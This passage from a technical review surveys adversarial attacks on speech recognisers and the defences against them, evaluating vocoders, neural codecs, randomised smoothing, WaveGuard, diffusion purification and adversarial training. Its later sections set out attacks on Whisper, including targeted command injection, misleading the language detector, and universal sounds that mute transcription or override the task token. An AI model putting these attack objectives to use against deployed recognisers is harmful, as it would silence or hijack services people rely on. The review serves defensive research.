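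| Defence | Clean WER | WER, $L_2$ limit 1.5 | WER, max-norm 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 87.9% | 115.4% |
| Noise added to the waveform | 15.7% | 70.6% | 93.3% |
| MelGAN | 14.8% | 84.2% | 104.0% |
| MelGAN with noise flooding | 16.0% | 52.4% | 65.6% |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 17.6% | 39.2% | 41.7% |
| Parallel WaveGAN with noise flooding | 19.2% | 40.5% | 41.0% |

These results cast doubt on the usual explanation that vocoders help mainly by discarding detail. Both vocoders start from a mel spectrogram, so they discard much the same detail, yet MelGAN on its own gave hardly any protection. Mehlman and colleagues point to the fresh random numbers that Parallel WaveGAN takes in every time, which make the attacker's gradient slightly different at each step. MelGAN has no such random input, and it improved a great deal once the team added noise.

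If the protection comes from randomness, an attacker can use the standard technique of averaging the gradient over several passes, as Qin and colleagues did for simulated rooms. The USC team tried this with five passes against MelGAN with noise flooding, and WER under the $L_2$ attack rose from 52.4% to 63.3%. That is still well below the undefended 87.9%, but five passes is a small number. They report no such test for Parallel WaveGAN, the stronger defence. Its 41.7% is also surprisingly low compared with the 76.7% that Żelasko and colleagues measured at the same max-norm with far fewer steps. Retraining on rebuilt speech may explain part of the gap.

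The noise was tuned to one kind of attack. The team compared 100 perturbed recordings with their originals, found that the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, and put more noise there. Compared with evenly spread noise, this lowered WER from 64.0% to 52.4% against the $L_2$ attack but raised it from 25.8% to 65.6% against the max-norm attack, so a defender can't choose the right noise without knowing which limit the attacker will observe. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, ordinary noise on the waveform did better than noise flooding, with a WER of 43.8% compared with 56.3%.

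### Rebuilding speech from codes

Researchers have since replaced the vocoder with neural audio codecs, networks that compress sound into a short series of codes and then reconstruct it. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested three of these codecs at USC, with funding from the National Science Foundation and the intelligence research agency IARPA.

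A codec's encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector. The codec finds the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, subtracts that entry from the vector, and repeats the process on the remainder with each successive codebook. A small change to the sound often leaves the nearest entry the same, which removes the perturbation.

On a small Whisper model, PGD with a max-norm of 0.001 gave a WER of 38.5%. The codecs cut this to 8.9–11.1% when the attacker ignored them. The team then tried a standard adaptive attack, which runs the real codec but computes gradients as if it were not there. Even with perturbations five times larger, WER was only about 7%.

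An attack with more information and a larger limit should not do less harm. Prescott and colleagues checked the attack's progress and found that it was barely improving its own objective. This happened because the lookup's output stays constant until the input changes enough to select another entry, so its true gradient is almost always zero, and a gradient computed as if the codec were absent ignores which entries are close.

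They therefore replaced the lookup, during the attack only, with a weighted average of all the entries:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\left(-\|r - e_j\|^2/\tau\right)}{\sum_{\ell} \exp\left(-\|r - e_\ell\|^2/\tau\right)}$$

Here $r$ is the vector to look up, $e_j$ is entry $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. When $\tau$ is large, many entries contribute and the gradient shows which way to change the sound. $\tau$ shrinks during the attack until the nearest entry has nearly all the weight, as in the real codec. The final test uses the real lookup.

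This attack generally produced much higher error rates than the standard one. It also largely removed the apparent advantage of a middling number of codebooks, the setting a defender would have chosen based on the earlier results. The researchers lowered $\tau$ on the same schedule for every codec, so an attacker who tuned the schedule to one codec could probably do more damage.

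## Defending a transcript instead of a single label

The teams at Johns Hopkins and USC mostly tried to clean up the sound before transcribing it. At Carnegie Mellon University, Olivier and Raj (2021) instead tried to adapt randomised smoothing, a defence for image classifiers that comes with a mathematical proof of robustness, to work on sentences. Their paper, *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, explains why the defences that had held up for images were hard to move to speech. Adversarial training needs a strong attack on every batch of training data, and strong attacks take much longer to compute for speech recognisers than for image classifiers. Some other methods prove robustness with mathematics that depends heavily on the network's architecture. Randomised smoothing only adds noise to the input, so in principle it works with any model.

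The US Army Research Laboratory and DARPA paid for the work. The paper does not name GARD, but Carnegie Mellon reportedly took part in that programme.

### What smoothing guarantees for a classifier

A smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. For a classifier $f$ this is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = k\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

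where $\eta$ is the noise and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's perturbation, the noisy copies of the attacked input look almost the same, as a group, as noisy copies of the original. The most common label is then unlikely to change.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this intuition into a theorem in 2019. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label under noise and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

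$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If 90% of noisy copies get one label and 10% get another, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is $1.28\sigma$.

The guarantee covers every perturbation inside that radius, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet, but not larger ones, even if they are inaudible. It also means only that the label stays the same, and the label may have been wrong to begin with. The defender estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

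### A hundred copies, a hundred transcripts

This noise degrades speech recognisers more than it degrades classifiers. On LibriSpeech's clean test set, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ raised DeepSpeech 2's word error rate (WER) from 9.7% to 27%, and $\sigma = 0.02$ raised it to 63%. For a sequence-to-sequence recogniser based on Espresso, the same noise levels raised WER from 5.7% to 12% and 35%, respectively.

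The vote also fails when the output is a transcript. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a hundred noisy copies will usually produce a clear winner, but the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length. Olivier and Raj found that, even with their most stable models and noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts, each with one vote.

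Suppose the recogniser gets each word right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all 20 words of a sentence right with probability $0.7^{20}$, or about once in 1,250 tries. A vote on whole sentences would therefore need thousands of copies to find the right one, although a separate vote on each word would easily pick the right word.

In their tests, a majority vote over 100 copies left DeepSpeech 2's WER at 27% with the weaker noise. With the stronger noise, the vote gave a WER of 69%, which is worse than transcribing one noisy copy. They also tried averaging the recogniser's scores for each frame before choosing letters, but this helped only slightly. An attack can also make a model extremely confident in a wrong answer, so a few copies with huge scores could dominate the average, whereas each copy counts once in a vote.

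### Voting word by word

Their solution borrows a tool from speech research called ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction). The US standards institute NIST introduced it in 1997 to combine the outputs of different recognisers. Olivier and Raj used it to combine transcripts from one recogniser:

1. Make 16 copies of the recording and add fresh noise to each.
2. Run a speech-enhancement filter on each copy to remove some of the noise. The filter estimates how strong the speech is relative to the noise.
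3. Transcribe every copy.
4. Line up the 16 transcripts and choose the most common word at each position.

A defender who can retrain the recogniser may skip the second step, the filter, and train on noisy speech instead. For DeepSpeech 2, one extra pass through the training data was enough, and adding the filter brought no further gain. The paper therefore tests a "trained" version without the filter and an "off-the-shelf" version with it.

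Lining up the transcripts is the difficult part of the last step, because noise makes the recogniser drop and insert words. ROVER takes the first transcript as a base and merges the others into it one at a time, each time finding the alignment with the fewest substitutions, insertions and deletions. It also uses the time at which each word occurs, which a CTC recogniser supplies through its frame labels. For the sequence-to-sequence model, the researchers had to estimate each word's time from the part of the audio that the decoder weighted most, which is less precise.

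Suppose the speaker says "turn off the light" and three noisy copies give three different transcripts:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | turn | of | the | light |
| Copy 2 | turn | off | the | night |
| Copy 3 | churn | off | (nothing) | light |
| Vote | turn | off | the | light |

No copy is correct and no two agree, so a vote on whole sentences has no winner, but voting word by word recovers the sentence. Leaving a word out also counts as a vote, so if two copies had left out "the", the result would have left it out too.

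The example works because the three copies make different mistakes. If two of them had written "on" for "off", the vote would have kept the error. Real errors do overlap, so voting removes only some of them. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a vote among 16 copies lowered DeepSpeech 2's WER from 27% to 20%, and 32 copies did no better. If the errors had been independent, they would have almost disappeared.

Training on noise helped far more than voting, and the two together worked best. The trained version had a WER of 9% with the weaker noise, slightly better than the undefended version's 9.7%, and 12% with the stronger noise. The off-the-shelf version had WERs of 14% and 26%. The sequence-to-sequence recogniser, which the researchers did not retrain, had WERs of 8.1% and 15%.

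The 16 copies fit in a single batch on a graphics card, which limits the extra time, though the card still does 16 times the work. Voting time grows faster than the number of copies, and Olivier and Raj considered more than 50 copies impractical.

### How the defended system did under attack

The attacker adapted to the defence by averaging the gradient over 16 noisy passes, and by running the real enhancement filter but leaving it out of the gradient calculation. Adapting the attack made a modest difference. Against the trained version with the stronger noise, WER at 35 dB was 29% without averaging and 34% with it.

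The next table shows results for DeepSpeech 2 on 100 recordings, with $\sigma = 0.02$ wherever the defence uses noise. The untargeted attack is PGD with 50 steps, and WER is capped at 100%. The last column is for Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, where a lower figure means the attacker needed a louder perturbation.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 25 dB | Loudness needed for a chosen sentence |
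|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 79% | 16 dB |
| Noise in training only | 13% | 46% | 83% | 15 dB |
| Noise in training and use, no vote | 19% | 35% | 64% | 8 dB |
| Noise in training and use, with vote | 14% | 34% | 60% | 8 dB |
| Noise, enhancement and vote, no retraining | 36% | 40% | 56% | 5 dB |

(Another table in the paper gives 31% instead of 36% for the last system without an attack.)

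The defence is strongest against targeted attacks. To make the defended system output a chosen sentence, the attacker needed about nine times the perturbation amplitude that worked on the undefended one. At 8 dB the perturbation has two fifths of the speech's amplitude, and the researchers say people could plainly hear it even after psychoacoustic masking, though they did not run a listening test.

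The abstract says that the strongest defence is "robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise". That claim holds for targeted attacks, which try to force a chosen transcript, but not for untargeted attacks, which only try to cause errors. The paper suggests that people would typically struggle to hear a perturbation above 20 to 25 dB. Under an untargeted attack at 35 dB, ten decibels fainter than the top of that range, the trained system already made more than twice as many errors as it did without an attack. At 25 dB it got most words wrong.

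The table also shows that the vote contributed little to robustness. It offset some of the accuracy lost to the noise, reducing errors on clean speech from 19% to 14%, but the results under attack are nearly the same with and without it. The noise provides most of the protection. The vote's small effect under attack is expected from the way ROVER works, because an effective attack pushes all 16 copies towards errors at once.

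Olivier and Raj criticise the earlier Hopkins study by Żelasko and colleagues for transcribing a single noisy copy instead of voting across several, which limited how much noise it could use, and for not using adaptive attacks. The first criticism is fair, though on Olivier and Raj's own evidence, voting would mainly have improved accuracy on clean speech. The second is too broad, since the Hopkins team did compute gradients through its vocoder when attacking DeepSpeech 2.

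### A guarantee that nobody can afford to compute

The theorem is about labels, so applying it to a transcript means turning the transcript into one. Olivier and Raj do this by choosing a reference sentence $s$ and an error threshold $k$, and asking of each noisy transcript whether its WER against $s$ is below $k$. There are now only two labels, yes and no. If the answer is yes with probability $p$ greater than one half, then for any perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

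$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

the answer stays yes more than half the time. The reference sentence is one the system produced itself, because nobody knows the true transcript in advance. The result therefore says that an attack cannot move the output far from what the system would have written anyway. It also describes individual noisy transcripts, and says nothing directly about the sentence that ROVER assembles from them.

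Estimating $p$ with useful confidence takes tens of thousands of noisy copies of each recording. The researchers had one graphics card and could not run that many. The system they tested uses 16 copies and has no formal guarantee, so the evidence for it is experimental, as it is for the Hopkins defences.

Even with unlimited computing, the guarantee would cover very little. With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the radius is about 0.047, and that limit applies to the whole recording, however long it is. Five seconds of audio has 80,000 samples, so the defence's own noise has an $L_2$ norm of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{80{,}000} = 5.7$, some 120 times the radius. This noise is usually 7 to 11 dB below the speech, so the guarantee would cover only perturbations about 49 to 53 dB below the speech or quieter. Most attacks in the literature are louder than that.

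### Comparing two transcripts to catch an attack

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), from the University of California, San Diego, tries only to detect attacks, not to recover the correct transcript. Small changes to the audio disrupt most attacks, so the detector transcribes the audio, alters it slightly, transcribes it again and counts how many characters differ. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same text both times, so a large difference suggests an attack. Under GARD's rules, this would not have counted as a complete defence.

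They tried five ways of altering the sound. Three were simple: rounding the samples to fewer levels, lowering and restoring the sampling rate, and filtering out very low and very high frequencies. The other two rebuilt the audio from a compact description of speech, either a mel spectrogram or linear predictive coding (LPC), which models the vocal tract as a filter. On 100 recordings from Common Voice, all five detected targeted attacks with at least 95% accuracy when the attacker did not know about them. Accuracy was lower for universal perturbations, at 83% to 92%, because these garble the text without replacing it with something quite different.

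An attacker who knows about the detector has to make both transcripts match the target $y_t$. With $h$ for the alteration, the adaptive attack minimises

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y_t\big) + L\big(f(h(x+\delta)),\, y_t\big)$$

The attack defeated the three simple alterations with quiet perturbations. The filter failed at −44 dB relative to the recording's peak, almost as quiet as an attack on the undefended system. Rebuilding the audio was a much stronger defense. With perturbations of −29 dB, the attack never made the rebuilt audio transcribe as the target phrase, and the mel spectrogram detector was still 95.5% accurate. Reducing the detectors to chance accuracy took perturbations of −15 dB for the mel version and −17 dB for LPC, which people can easily hear.

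These are good results for a method that needs little computation, especially since the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. An earlier detector from Yang and colleagues did much worse. It checked whether the transcript of the first part of a recording matched the start of the full transcript, and a later adaptive attack evaded it every time. But Hussain and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only on a CTC recogniser and only for chosen phrases. Someone who wants to keep a recording from being transcribed at all may not mind if the detector flags it.

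WaveGuard leaves the transcript unchanged, so it reduces accuracy only through false alarms. It has to alter each recording and transcribe the altered version, which can run in parallel with the original transcription. On an ordinary processor, the alteration took between 0.001 and 0.78 seconds per recording, while DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds to transcribe one.

### Purifying audio with a diffusion model

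Olivier and Raj had suggested that a network trained to remove their kind of noise might do better than a standard filter. A diffusion model is such a network. Its makers add noise to clean recordings in many small steps and train it to reverse them. To purify a suspicious recording, the defender adds a little noise and then has the model remove it, in the hope that the perturbation goes too. After $n$ steps of noise the recording is

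$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_n}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_n}\; z, \qquad \bar{\alpha}_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\beta_i)$$

where $z$ is random noise and $\beta_i$ sets how much of it step $i$ adds.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for speech as AudioPure in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. They tested it on single spoken commands, where the system only has to choose one label. It beat adversarial training by up to 20 percentage points under adaptive attacks that computed gradients through the whole purification process. Because the output was a single label, they could also combine AudioPure with randomised smoothing to get a provable guarantee of robustness.

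Whole sentences were much harder. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack against DeepSpeech on 900 recordings, then purified the results with a model whose full process has 200 steps. Two steps stopped every targeted attack. With their settings, two steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017, close to the stronger noise in the Carnegie Mellon tests.

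On recordings of six to seven seconds, the purifier cut the share of characters transcribed correctly from 86% to 65% for clean speech. Under attack, it raised that share from 25% to only 40%, so it removed the attacker's sentence without recovering most of the speaker's. The attack also did not account for the purifier. Even faint random noise undoes Carlini and Wagner's attack, so reducing its success rate to zero is weak evidence for the defense.

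On a consumer graphics card, purifying such a recording took 1.7 seconds with one step and 4.8 seconds with five, while DeepSpeech took 2.2 seconds to transcribe it. Kühne and colleagues also used the purifier as a detector, as in WaveGuard. It caught at least 94% of attacks but also flagged about one in five clean recordings.

Later work has tried to make defenses as effective for sentences as they are for commands. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes WavePurifier as extending diffusion to longer recordings through hierarchical purification. The paper also reports that purification can erase the subtle traces that reveal synthetic speech, so using it may make a service worse at screening for fake voices.

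### How coarse a codec should be

A neural audio codec that uses few codebooks reproduces sound coarsely, discarding most of the perturbation but also some of the speech. Adding codebooks preserves more of both. Prescott and colleagues usually found the lowest error rates at an intermediate number of codebooks when the attacker did not account for the codec.

An earlier version of the study, *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026), described this as a stable property of codecs, and its abstract says that the gains "persist under adaptive attacks". The revised version has a new title and a different conclusion. Under the attack that follows the codebook lookup more closely, errors often fell or levelled off as the number of codebooks grew, instead of rising again past a middle setting.

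Codecs have a clear advantage over ordinary compression against an attacker who doesn't account for them. When the study's Whisper model was attacked, WER was near 19% with MP3 and Opus, a format common in internet calls, and about 9% to 11% with the codecs. On wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus did more harm than the attack, raising WER from 10% to about 17%. The codecs probably add one or two percentage points to WER on clean speech. With one of them, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 5.2% even under attack, compared with 3.9% for undefended clean speech. The team used the codecs as published, without retraining anything, but does not report how long they take to run.

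### Adversarial training and the attack of June 2026

The developer does nearly all the extra computation that adversarial training requires. The finished recogniser runs as fast as before, but with the seven-step PGD used at Hopkins, each training batch takes about eight passes through the network instead of one.

The method's weakness against attacks unlike those in training became very visible in June 2026. For *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a team from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) and Wuhan University took four adversarially trained versions of the small Whisper model and attacked them without adding anything to the waveform. An encoder called WavLM, which learned from speech without transcripts, first converts the recording into a series of vectors that describe its sounds. The attacker changes these vectors slightly, and a vocoder turns them back into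 speech:

$$x_{adv} = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|E(x)\|} \le 0.1$$

Here $E$ is the encoder and $V$ is the vocoder. Fifty gradient steps adjust $\delta$ to make the correct transcript improbable, with a penalty for jitter and excess energy above 6,000 Hz. The attack uses a vocoder, the kind of tool the Hopkins team had used to strip perturbations out of speech, to build the perturbation in.

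The team computed every attack on the original Whisper model, then tested the defended models on the same audio files. The table gives WER on LibriSpeech. VMI-FGSM is a multi-step variant of FGSM designed to transfer to other models.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Feature-vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7% to 5.9% | 8.1% to 9.8% | 30.3% to 39.1% | 67.2% to 71.3% |
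| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |
| PVP Vote, a voting defence | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

Adversarial training recovers 91% to 94% of the accuracy lost to PGD, just short of DARPA's final goal of 95%. It recovers only 6% to 12% of the accuracy lost to the feature-vocoder attack. The results in Mandarin were similar.

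A year earlier, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) had proposed the low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, as a possible defence for Whisper. The filter reduces errors under PGD by almost three quarters, but it recovers only about a tenth of the accuracy lost to the new attack.

The figures for the older attacks make the defences look better than they are, because none of those attacks was designed with the defence in mind. The new attack was also designed without knowledge of the defences, which makes its success more striking.

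When the team rebuilt the speech without trying to fool Whisper, WER was 6.6%, so vocoder distortion does not explain the errors. A small panel of ten volunteers transcribed the attacked recordings with a WER of 5.5%, so people could still follow them. The volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of clean and attacked clips indistinguishable, and noticed no significant distortion in 92% of the attacked clips they heard alone.

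In a first test through a loudspeaker and smartphones, with 100 recordings from three speakers, the word error rate was 78% for attacked speech and 7% for clean speech. But the attack only makes transcripts inaccurate, and the paper does not try to make the recognizer output a chosen sentence.

The obvious response is to add such recordings to adversarial training, but the team did not test this. Each one takes about ten seconds to compute on a data-centre graphics card, so attacking 100,000 training recordings once would take one card more than 11 days.

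## The attacks on Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, and it has become the most studied sequence-to-sequence recogniser, largely because anyone can download its weights. It comes in five sizes, from tiny (39 million parameters) to large (1.55 billion). The four smaller sizes have both multilingual and English-only versions. OpenAI trained the English-only versions, marked ".en", on 438,000 hours of English speech.

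### Settings written as tokens

One Whisper network can transcribe speech, translate it into English or identify the language. The software selects the job by starting the decoder off with a few special tokens, which do not appear in the transcript. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, describe the sequence. The first token marks the start of a transcript, the second names the language, and the third asks for either transcription or translation. The decoder then writes text until it chooses an end-of-text token. With $\ell$ for the language token and $T$ for the task token, the probability of a transcript is

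$$P(Y \mid X, \ell, T) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \ell, T, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, X)$$

Both tokens are inputs to each prediction, and the formula does not guarantee that the output will match them. The decoder follows them only because of its training. The audio $X$ is also an input, so an attacker who controls only the audio may be able to override the settings.

### The first tests

Olivier and Raj were the first to test Whisper against adversarial audio. They had access to the model's weights and altered digital files from LibriSpeech, using 75 recordings for untargeted attacks and 17 for targeted ones. A targeted attack on the medium model took about 25 minutes per recording. The baseline in the table is a SpeechBrain recogniser with 165 million parameters.

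| Model | Clean WER | WER, 40 dB | WER, 35 dB | Target sentence produced (of 17) | Average SNR of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 63.2% | 75.9% | 17 | 37.0 dB |
| tiny.en | 3.4% | 87.8% | 99.0% | 16 | 41.3 dB |
| base.en | 3.0% | 81.7% | 92.8% | 17 | 38.7 dB |
| small.en | 1.9% | 53.9% | 67.2% | 14 | 40.0 dB |
| medium.en | 1.7% | 39.3% | 52.9% | 13 | 40.5 dB |
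| tiny | 5.8% | 96.1% | 103% | 14 | 36.6 dB |
| base | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% | 13 | 35.1 dB |
| small | 2.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 9 | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 1.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 11 | 29.5 dB |
| large | 1.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 14 | 26.6 dB |

The large model's word error rate (WER) was 45.3% at 35 dB and still 34.1% at 40 dB. Larger models resisted the attacks better than smaller ones, but even the best was too inaccurate for captions. Whisper's resistance to white noise did not extend to these attacks.

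In the targeted attacks, the attacker tried to make Whisper transcribe every recording as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", word for word. This worked 60 times out of 68 on the English-only models and 47 times out of 68 on the multilingual models of the same sizes. Attacks on the multilingual model also needed a louder perturbation at all four sizes. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help against targeted attacks. The direction of the benefit is consistent, but its size is uncertain because each model was tested on only 17 recordings.

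The results for the two largest models don't fit the paper's rule for success. Olivier and Raj say they counted a targeted attack as successful only if its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was above 30 dB, yet they report average SNRs for successful attacks of 29.5 dB on medium and 26.6 dB on large. Either some of the successes used perturbations too loud to count, or the averages include failures. The search starts with a loud perturbation and makes it quieter each time it succeeds, so it may have produced some of the target sentences only at a louder setting. The attacker may have used more noise on the large model, which could explain why its 14 successes make it look easier to control than small or medium.

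### Why the first token was hard to move

Carlini and Wagner's original attack did not work well on Whisper. Olivier and Raj traced this to the first token, which is probably hard to change because no earlier words of the target help to predict it.

The attack's loss can hide this problem because it averages over the whole sentence and scores each token as if the earlier target tokens were already in place. Suppose a target has eight tokens, and Whisper gives the first a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.95. The average loss is 0.33, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.72, so the attack seems close to success. But Whisper will probably start with a different token, and the other seven probabilities will no longer apply, because they were calculated with the target's first token in place.

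Olivier and Raj dealt with this by giving the first token extra weight. With $L_i$ for the loss on token $i$ of a target with $n$ tokens, they minimised

$$\frac{1}{n+\lambda}\Big[(1+\lambda)\,L_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} L_i\Big]$$

and set $\lambda = 1$, so the first token counted twice. All the targeted results in the table use this version.

The decoder's reliance on its own earlier output makes a targeted attack harder to start. It probably helps an untargeted attack, which can begin with any wrong words. The decoder then predicts later words partly from text the speaker never said.

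### Misleading the language detector

Olivier and Raj also attacked the token Whisper uses to mark the language. They perturbed 100 Common Voice recordings in each of seven languages to make the medium model identify the language as English, Tagalog or Serbian. The perturbations were at 45 dB and took 30 steps to compute, compared with 200 for the untargeted attacks on the words.

The word error rate (WER) went above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, it could reach 75% or more. For the best-represented languages, such as English and Italian, it rose by 16 to 60 percentage points. For the rarest languages, the output was mostly a meaningless mixture of the true language and the false one.

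The attack had no effect when the attacker pushed English recordings towards English. This suggests that noise this faint does little harm by itself and that most of the damage comes from the wrong language token.

Olivier and Raj did not test why the attack does the most damage in rare languages. A likely reason is that the model has learned only a weak connection between Armenian sounds and Armenian text, so its output depends more on the language token. In English, the model may still recover some words from the sound alone, despite the wrong label.

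They also made a universal version, a single 30-second perturbation that pushes Whisper towards identifying any recording as Serbian. They computed it from 70 recordings and tested it on others. At 40 dB, it raised WER by 20 to 40 points in every language, a weaker effect than that of the tailored attack.

Setting the language by hand skips the detector, so a service that handles only one language can avoid this attack without any drawback. A site that accepts videos in any language can't do that as easily, and it is more likely to receive speech in the languages that the attack damages most.

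### What smoothing recovered

Randomised smoothing seemed a promising defence for Whisper, because the model is already robust to random noise and might not need retraining. Olivier and Raj tried it on the multilingual base model, with two levels of noise.

| Standard deviation of added noise | WER, no attack | WER, 40 dB | WER, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
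| 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The weaker noise did better in every column. It cut WER at 35 dB from 90.3% to 35.6%, recovering 63% of the accuracy lost to the attack, but it almost tripled the errors on clean speech.

Olivier and Raj describe this as a brief check and do not say whether the attacker averaged gradients over the added noise, as the attacker did in their earlier smoothing study. If not, a better-adapted attack could do more damage. They suggest that larger Whisper models might give better results, but they did not test this. The suggestion is plausible because the large model's WER was less than half the base model's in white noise as strong as the speech.

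### A sound that stops the transcript

The attacks above change the recording itself. Raina and colleagues, at Cambridge, instead put a short sound in front of it and left the speech untouched. They wanted a single sound $a$ that would make Whisper choose the end-of-text token before writing any words, whatever recording $x^{(j)}$ came next:

$$\max_{\|a\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{j} \log P\big(y_1 = \text{end of text} \mid a \oplus x^{(j)}\big)$$

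Here $\oplus$ means that one piece of audio follows the other. The sound lasted 0.64 seconds, and its amplitude could not exceed 0.02, where the maximum is 1.

The team made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, covering every size except large. They tested the sounds on 2,939 LibriSpeech recordings that had not been used to make them. Each sound caused its model to produce an empty transcript for at least 97.8% of the recordings, while the normal transcripts averaged nearly 18 words. Random noise of the same length had no effect. The sounds also caused empty transcripts for more than 92% of recordings from TED talks, BBC programmes and a collection of volunteers' speech.

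Computing a sound took between half an hour and eight and a half hours on one data-centre processor, depending on the model. An attacker could then put it before any number of recordings without further computation. In principle it could also work on live speech, because it finishes before the speaker starts, but the team tested it only by joining digital files.

Whisper also checks whether a recording contains speech, but this check did not cause the silence. In separate tests, it never classified speech as absent. Raina and colleagues measured how sharply the first token's probability changed with small changes to each part of the audio. In successful attacks on the tiny model, the first token was far more sensitive to the 0.64 seconds of sound added before the speech than to the speech itself (835 versus 4.8). In failed attacks, it was more sensitive to the speech (192 versus 101).

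The attack failed mostly on long recordings. On the medium model, transcripts of the failures averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the successes. The attack still cut the failures' average to 25 words, mainly by making the model leave words out.

The paper calls the sound imperceptible, but it includes no listening test and says the sound is probably similar to static. A brief hiss at the start of a video may not make anyone suspicious, but that doesn't make it imperceptible.

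Raina and colleagues made the sound using English recordings with Whisper set to transcribe, then tested it on four other languages with Whisper set to translate. It still silenced the tiny model at least 94% of the time, but it silenced the medium model only 10.5% of the time for French and 50.7% for German. Because the test changed the language and the task together, it can't show which of them weakened the attack. Each sound was also made for one model, and those made for the tiny model had no effect on the larger ones.

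Simple defences stopped the original attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that the attack gave the small model a WER of 99.5% without a defence, but 7.5% with a low-pass filter and 6.8% with the AudioPure purifier. The two figures with a defence are within about one point of the same system's WER on clean speech. However, the attacker had not planned for either defence. An attacker could easily include a filter in the optimisation, and would have to do so only once because the sound is universal.

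### Partial suppression

The muting attack demands that the very first token be end-of-text. Wong and Shen relaxed this by rewarding the token anywhere among the first $m$ positions:

$$\max_{\|a\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{j} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P\big(y_i = \text{end of text} \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1},\, a \oplus x^{(j)}\big)$$

The idea suits a decoder that uses the whole recording to predict each token, because a sound that fails to stop the first token can still stop the second.

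They first found that the original attack still worked on tiny.en and small.en with about a quarter of the amplitude, and with a sound of about 0.4 seconds. They then compared the two objectives at the lower amplitude. On tiny.en, the relaxed version produced empty transcripts 97.9% of the time and the original 80.4%. On small.en, the relaxed version produced them 22.5% of the time and the original 94.8%, but the relaxed attack had not finished converging.

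Wong and Shen conclude that partial suppression is promising, but their evidence is weak. They ran most experiments only once, and their main comparison appears to have some values in the wrong rows. It lists 99.5% empty transcripts alongside an average length of 123, which is the normal length without an attack. The clear improvement comes from the smallest model, where suppression was almost total anyway.

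A transcript that breaks off early could still be worse than an empty one, because a reader may not notice that the rest is missing. On small.en, the relaxed attack cut the average transcript length by almost half, though this was not the result the researchers had hoped for.

An attacker can also try to keep the end-of-text token from appearing. *SlothSpeech* (2023) describes an attack that makes recognisers take up to 40 times as long. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) applies the same idea to speech language models. The attack's success rate fell from 84% to 12% without the part that suppresses the end token.

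### Turning transcription into translation

If a sound can act as the end-of-text token, a sound may also be able to override the task token. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) set the medium model to transcribe French and searched for a sound that would make it translate into English instead. They used Whisper's own translations as the targets and again put one fixed sound before every recording.

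| Whisper's setting | Added sound | Output in English | WER against a human English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | None | 0% | 115% |
| Transcribe | 0.64 s, peak 0.02 | 42.9% | 91.5% |
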